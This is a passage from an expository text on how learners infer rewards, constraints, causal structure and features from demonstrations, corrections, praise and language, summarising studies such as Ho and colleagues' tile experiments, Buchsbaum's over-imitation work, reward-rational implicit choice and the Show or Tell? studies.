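| Person | Literal robot (%) | Pragmatic robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the robot will infer | 80 | 60 |
| Teaches | 80 | 100 |

These figures follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, with the pragmatic robot doing worst when the person isn't teaching. But the literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, whatever they do, while the pragmatic robot fails the half of those wanting the tall shape who happen to start at the side. These people can avoid the failure next time by starting on top.

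## What else does a demonstration tell the learner?

The learners described so far infer a reward function or a goal and treat almost everything else as known. Someone who watches a tutor open a jar may also learn which way the lid turns, whether the tap on the rim was necessary, and that the tutor has weak wrists. Sigaud and colleagues left open which of these the task channel conveys. The question is hard because many explanations can fit the same behaviour. Here are eight possible explanations for a tutor walking around the orange tile.

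| What the detour may reveal | Possible explanation | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | The tutor weighs a penalty for the tile against the extra steps | The tutor crosses the tile once the detour is long enough |
| A constraint | The tutor has a rule never to step on orange | The tutor goes around however long the detour is |
| A goal | The tutor wanted something beside the long route, not the exit | The tutor stops there, or follows the thing when someone moves it |
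| A subgoal or method | The tutor always goes past the window | The tutor passes the window from other starting points too, even when it is out of the way |
| Causal structure | The tile gives way under weight | The learner sees something heavy land on the tile |
| A relevant feature | The tile is wet, and its colour doesn't matter | The tutor crosses a dry orange tile and avoids a wet white one |
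| A belief | The tutor doesn't know that the short route leads to the exit | The tutor changes routes after seeing a map |
| An ability | The tutor's wheelchair can't get over the tile's edge | The tutor crosses once there is a ramp |

Most of this evidence requires a change to the scene or the tutor, so a learner that only watches may wait a long time for it. Even after such a change, some explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, a tutor who takes a detour of 50 steps to avoid orange tiles may have a rule against crossing them or a penalty above 50 for doing so. The learner can tell which only if the tutor eventually crosses, which would show that it is a penalty.

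The difference affects what the learner should do. A robot with legs has no reason to copy a detour that the tutor took because they use a wheelchair, but it should avoid a tile that gives way.

### How much one demonstration conveys

One way to compare these kinds of content is to measure how much a demonstration reduces the learner's uncertainty about each. Entropy can again measure this uncertainty, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. A learner that considers penalties of 0 and 4 equally likely for the tile has 1 bit of uncertainty. One trip along the long route raises the probability of the higher penalty to 0.88 and lowers the entropy to 0.53 bits, so it conveys 0.47 bits. A second trip conveys another 0.40 bits.

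These figures depend on the learner as much as on the trip. The table shows what learners with different assumptions infer about the tile from the same trip. Each learner starts by assigning equal probability to every possibility it considers.

| Penalties the learner considers | Model of the tutor | Bits conveyed about the tile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | β = 1 | 0.47 |
| 0 or 4 | β = 0.1 | 0.01 |
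| 0, 2, 4 or 6 | β = 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 or 6 | β = 1 | 0.002 |
| 0 or 4 | β = 1, but the tutor may not know the short route | 0.05 |

In the last row, the learner has to infer both the penalty and whether the tutor knew the short route from a single trip. The trip raises the probability of the higher penalty to only 0.63, and the probability that the tutor didn't know the short route to 0.67. If the learner later finds out that the tutor knew both routes, the probability of the higher penalty rises to 0.88. A learner that allows for more explanations therefore learns less about each one at first, but it can use later evidence to reinterpret what it saw.

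A demonstration can also increase the learner's uncertainty. If a learner is 88 per cent sure that the tile is harmless, seeing the detour lowers that to 50 per cent and raises its entropy by 0.47 of a bit. The average reduction in entropy, taken over everything the learner expects the tutor might do, is called the *expected information gain* and can't be negative. Neither the reduction nor its average measures whether the learner is right. If the tutor systematically favours the worse route, the entropy of the first learner in the table still falls by 0.47 of a bit as it becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

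### How the world works

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues followed their experiment on coloured tiles with one in which the tutor had to show how tiles behave. Eighty people moved around a grid with green tiles that could carry them two cells instead of one, taking them over a dangerous red tile. The green tiles did this three times out of four in rounds where they were strong and once out of four in rounds where they were weak. Players earned 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for each step and 10 for landing on red.

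All the players knew whether the tiles were strong or weak. Thirty-nine of them simply played. The other 41 also knew that a partner would watch and guess which kind the tiles were, and they won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer. Everyone played eight layouts twice, once with each kind of tile.

An observer can learn about the tiles from the tutor's decision to jump as well as from whether the jump succeeds. Suppose the tutor can either jump over a red tile or take a detour that loses 4 points. The jump loses 2.5 points on average if the tiles are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. With β = 1, the tutor attempts the jump with probability 0.82 if the tiles are strong and 0.03 if they are weak, so the attempt alone multiplies the odds of strong tiles by 28. Failure is three times as likely with weak tiles, but if the odds were even at the start, they are still about 9 to 1 in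 favour of strong tiles after a failed jump. An observer who only counted outcomes would conclude from the same failure that the tiles were probably weak.

Ho and colleagues simulated tutors who expected each kind of observer. Both jumped more often than a tutor who was just playing, but only the one who expected the observer to consider intentions took more risky jumps. The people who were showing made 0.71 more jumps per round than the people who were just playing, and the odds that a given jump was risky were 2.7 times as high. This is good evidence that the people who were showing expected their partners to work out what they were trying to do.

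The model comparison supports the same conclusion. Adding the observer's beliefs to the model of the tutor improved its fit much more for people who were showing than for people who were playing. The likelihood-ratio statistic averaged 32 per person for showing and 4.5 for playing, while the three extra parameters would produce about 3 by chance. The small improvement for playing was still statistically significant, even though nobody was watching, so the model may also fit a little behaviour that has nothing to do with teaching.

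Then 320 new observers watched the recordings. Their odds of judging the tiles correctly were about 2.3 times as high when the tutor had been showing, but they were no more confident, unlike the observers of the coloured tiles.

A risky jump reveals what the tutor believes about the tiles. It is good evidence about the tiles themselves only if the tutor is well informed, which was always true here.

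Children make similar inferences about causes. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Butler and Markman in which children saw an adult's block land on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult dropped the block by accident, placed it there without comment, or first said "Look, watch this". The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with them if the adult had spoken first, but three-year-olds showed no difference. All the children had seen the paperclips stick to the block, so the extra effort must have come from how the four-year-olds interpreted the adult's behaviour.

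### Which steps are necessary

A tutor's method usually includes steps that don't matter. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, tested how preschool children decide which steps to copy. An experimenter told 81 children that she didn't know how to make a toy play music. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling, and showed each sequence twice.

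Each letter here stands for one action. In one condition, ABC worked and two other sequences failed. In a second, ABC, DBC and EBC worked, while two sequences without the pair BC failed, which suggests that the first action is unnecessary. In a third, the children saw the same five sequences as in the second, but all of them worked, so the final C alone might be enough.

In a second experiment, another 27 children saw exactly what the BC group had seen, but this time the experimenter said that she knew how the toy worked and would show them. The table shows how many children did each thing on their turn.

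| What the children saw | All three actions | Only BC | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ABC works | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Anything ending in BC works | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Anything ending in C works | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Anything ending in BC works, shown by a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children in the second row left out the first action, although nobody had ever shown them BC on its own. None of the children with the teacher did so. Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this with the formula

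P(h | a, e) ∝ P(e | h, a) P(a | h) P(h),

where h is a hypothesis about which sequences work, a is the sequence the adult performs and e is what the toy does. If the adult is trying things at random, P(a | h) is the same for every hypothesis and makes no difference. A teacher who knows that BC is enough would probably show just BC, so three actions from a teacher are evidence that all three are necessary.

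The model fitted the children's choices closely, with a correlation of 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second, with the same settings. These correlations cover only a few types of response, so they are less impressive than they look. The experimenter's script also changed both whether the teacher knew how the toy worked and whether the teacher meant to teach, and the children may have responded to either.

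Communication also changed how infants interpreted the adult who switched on a light with her forehead. In a later version by Király and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues discuss, the adult either called the infant by name first or did not interact with them. Infants copied her use of her head more when her hands were free than when she was holding a blanket, but only if she had addressed them. On this interpretation, the free hands matter because they show that a teacher chose the odd method over an easier one.

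However, copying an unnecessary step doesn't always involve reasoning about a teacher. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high levels of such copying in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. This fits a simpler policy of copying everything at first and dropping steps after some experience. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* notes that people across cultures copy unnecessary steps, but that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop any step they recognise as irrelevant.

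In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) compared 39 children with 21 capuchin monkeys. Both species were sensitive to whether a step could plausibly cause the result and to the demonstrator's communicative cues, but only the children seemed to take those cues as a sign of teaching.

A step with no physical effect, like clinking glasses before a drink, may also have a social purpose. A learner that judges each step by its effect on the final state will discard the clink, even if it was the step the tutor most wanted to teach.

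### Which features matter

Most methods for inferring rewards start with a designer's list of features. If the tutor detours around a wet patch of floor and the list includes colour but not wetness, the learner will attribute the detour to the patch's colour or fail to explain it. More demonstrations may help a learner that works from raw sensor data, but each one also reflects everything else the tutor cares about, which makes the missing feature hard to isolate.

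*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) describes a robot that asks about the missing feature directly. The robot starts with a set of known features and adjusts its reward function when a person corrects its movement. If none of its features can explain a correction, it asks the person to guide it from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. Suppose the robot is carrying coffee over a laptop and the person pushes its arm aside. The person would then start the arm directly above the laptop and move it slowly away.

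*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls such a movement a *feature trace* and requires the feature's value to fall throughout. Every earlier state therefore has a higher value than every later one, so a trace of ten states gives 45 ordered pairs. The robot learns the feature from these pairs and adds it to the reward function. In experiments with a robot arm and a simulated user study, the method needed less data than learning a whole reward function from demonstrations, and the learned reward function generalised better to new situations. The paper also extends the method to the case where a person teaches all the features one at a time, then demonstrates the task to show how they combine.

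A feature trace uses the task channel, but the person moves the robot's arm without doing any part of the task. A learner that mistook the trace for an ordinary demonstration would infer that the person wanted the arm to start above the laptop.

### Demonstrations, corrections and praise

A push on the robot's arm, a word of praise and a full demonstration look very different, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret them all with one formula. They treat each signal as a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding* ψ translates each option into a trajectory for the robot, and the person chooses with probability

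P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the return of a trajectory and the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. This is Boltzmann rationality with a translation step. To interpret a new kind of signal, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour.

| Signal | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
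| Comparison | Two trajectories that the robot presents | The trajectory that the person picks |
| Correction | Every possible push | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, punishment | For praise, what the robot did; for punishment, what the person had expected |
| Switching off | Switch off, do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
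| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | All trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability |

The options available to the tutor determine what the learner can infer from a signal. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug, and its reward depends on whether it avoids the rug, keeps the rug clean and reaches its goal. A demonstration gives evidence about all three, because the tutor could have walked on the rug or gone somewhere else. A correction gives similar evidence about the rug but none about the goal, because every corrected trajectory still ends there. Comparing two trajectories that both reach the goal also gives no evidence about the goal.

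Praise is hard to interpret because it can depend on what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Suppose a robot takes a five-step route, each step carries a penalty of 1, and β = 1. A person who expected seven steps praises it with probability 0.88, while a person who expected four does so with probability 0.27. If one person's expectation changed from seven steps to four, a learner that treats praise as the reward itself would wrongly conclude that the route had become worse. To avoid this mistake, the robot has to estimate what the person expected, which it usually can't observe.

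Signals also differ in how much information they can convey. A comparison has two possible answers, so it conveys at most 1 bit on average. In a demonstration, the tutor selects one trajectory from thousands, which can convey much more. However, a comparison can cover behaviour that no good tutor would demonstrate, such as driving into a wall, because the person only judges a hypothetical case and nobody has to carry it out.

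Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot should ask for whichever signal has the highest expected information gain. They tested a simpler version in simulation, on 25 × 25 grids where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. In each of ten rounds, the robot chose the demonstration or comparison it expected to leave the fewest candidate reward functions. Demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both worked better than demonstrations alone and faster than comparisons alone.

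The simulated people never made mistakes, and a demonstration took no more effort than a comparison. The robot also scored demonstrations by their average result and comparisons by their worst, which favours demonstrations. This scoring can't fully explain why the robot started with demonstrations, since they also narrowed the candidates faster at first when the robot used only one kind of signal. The switch to comparisons would probably come earlier with real people, who find it much easier to pick between two videos than to operate a robot arm.

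If the learner accepts several kinds of signal, it can multiply their probabilities as it would those of successive demonstrations. The person's choice of signal is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it instead, so the robot was probably doing something that a nudge would not have fixed.

### Showing and telling

Language can convey any of the eight kinds of content in the first table if the tutor and learner share the words for it. *Show or Tell?*, the 2020 study of mismatched perception, tested what happens when they don't. A learner had eight seconds per round to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A shape's value depended on both its colour and its form. Pink circles, for example, were worth the most. After each round, a teacher who knew the values either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Half the teachers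 saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, and the others saw only the values.

The table shows the learners' average total scores over ten rounds, for 164 pairs.

| | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Learners without a teacher also scored 59, so chat didn't help on average when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. These teachers wrote about positions or particular objects, such as "top left corner is the best", which helped little in the next round. Demonstrations worked equally well in both cases, because the learner could look at the objects the teacher collected and work out what they had in common.

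A teacher who picks up a pink circle may be showing that pink is good, that circles are good, or that only the combination is. Learners who watched demonstrations made choices suggesting that they had learned to like circles in general. Only learners whose teachers could write about colours and shapes gave the combination its full weight.

A 2023 follow-up, also called *Show or Tell?*, varied the complexity of the rule. Objects came in two colours and two shapes, and were either filled or hollow, making eight kinds. Each kind was either good or bad, so there were 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and identifying one takes 8 bits if all are equally likely. A message such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" can identify the rule in one sentence, while a demonstration that collects five objects shows at most five of the eight kinds.

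Demonstration and language both worked well for teaching a rule with one feature. Language worked better for complex rules, and learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule that was too simple. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the features from the teachers, which again impaired teaching by language much more than teaching by demonstration.

In both studies, most teachers who demonstrated played for the highest score. In the 2020 study they did so even though they knew their points wouldn't count, and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where they did anything else. In the 2023 study, 75 per cent of the demonstrations earned the maximum score. The people who walked back and forth over safe tiles to teach behaved differently, perhaps because the teachers in these two studies had only eight seconds per round and a larger set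 of rules to convey. A learner should therefore be cautious about assuming that a tutor who means to teach will act differently from one who is only playing for points.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a learner that combines advice with its own experience. It plays simple video games without knowing the rules, and represents each hypothesis about them as a short program T that it can run. It updates the probability of each program by

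P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) P(L | T) P(T),

where E is what has happened in the game so far and L is a written message from an earlier player. To estimate P(E | T), the learner replays its own actions under the hypothetical rules and counts how often the same events occur. For P(L | T), a language model reads the rules, and the learner uses the probability that the model would then write that exact message. "Avoid yellow" is more probable from someone who believes that yellow objects kill.

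In ten games, advice from human players reduced the median number of lives needed per level from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. Warnings were especially useful, and in four of the games, players who received them died 37 to 67 per cent less often. Advice helped least in games that depend on quick reactions, where watching a skilled player might have helped more.

About 11 per cent of the messages contained errors. In one game, a person and the model both received a false warning about harmless green blocks, and neither touched the blocks in the first three attempts. Other players touched them five times on average in those attempts, so they could find out that the blocks were safe. Colas and colleagues conclude that the model needs a way to judge how reliable advice is.

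The learner never watched anyone else play, so the experiment doesn't compare telling with showing. The formula could include a demonstration D as another factor, P(D | T), but the learner would then have to infer the tutor's goals and abilities as well as the rules of the game.
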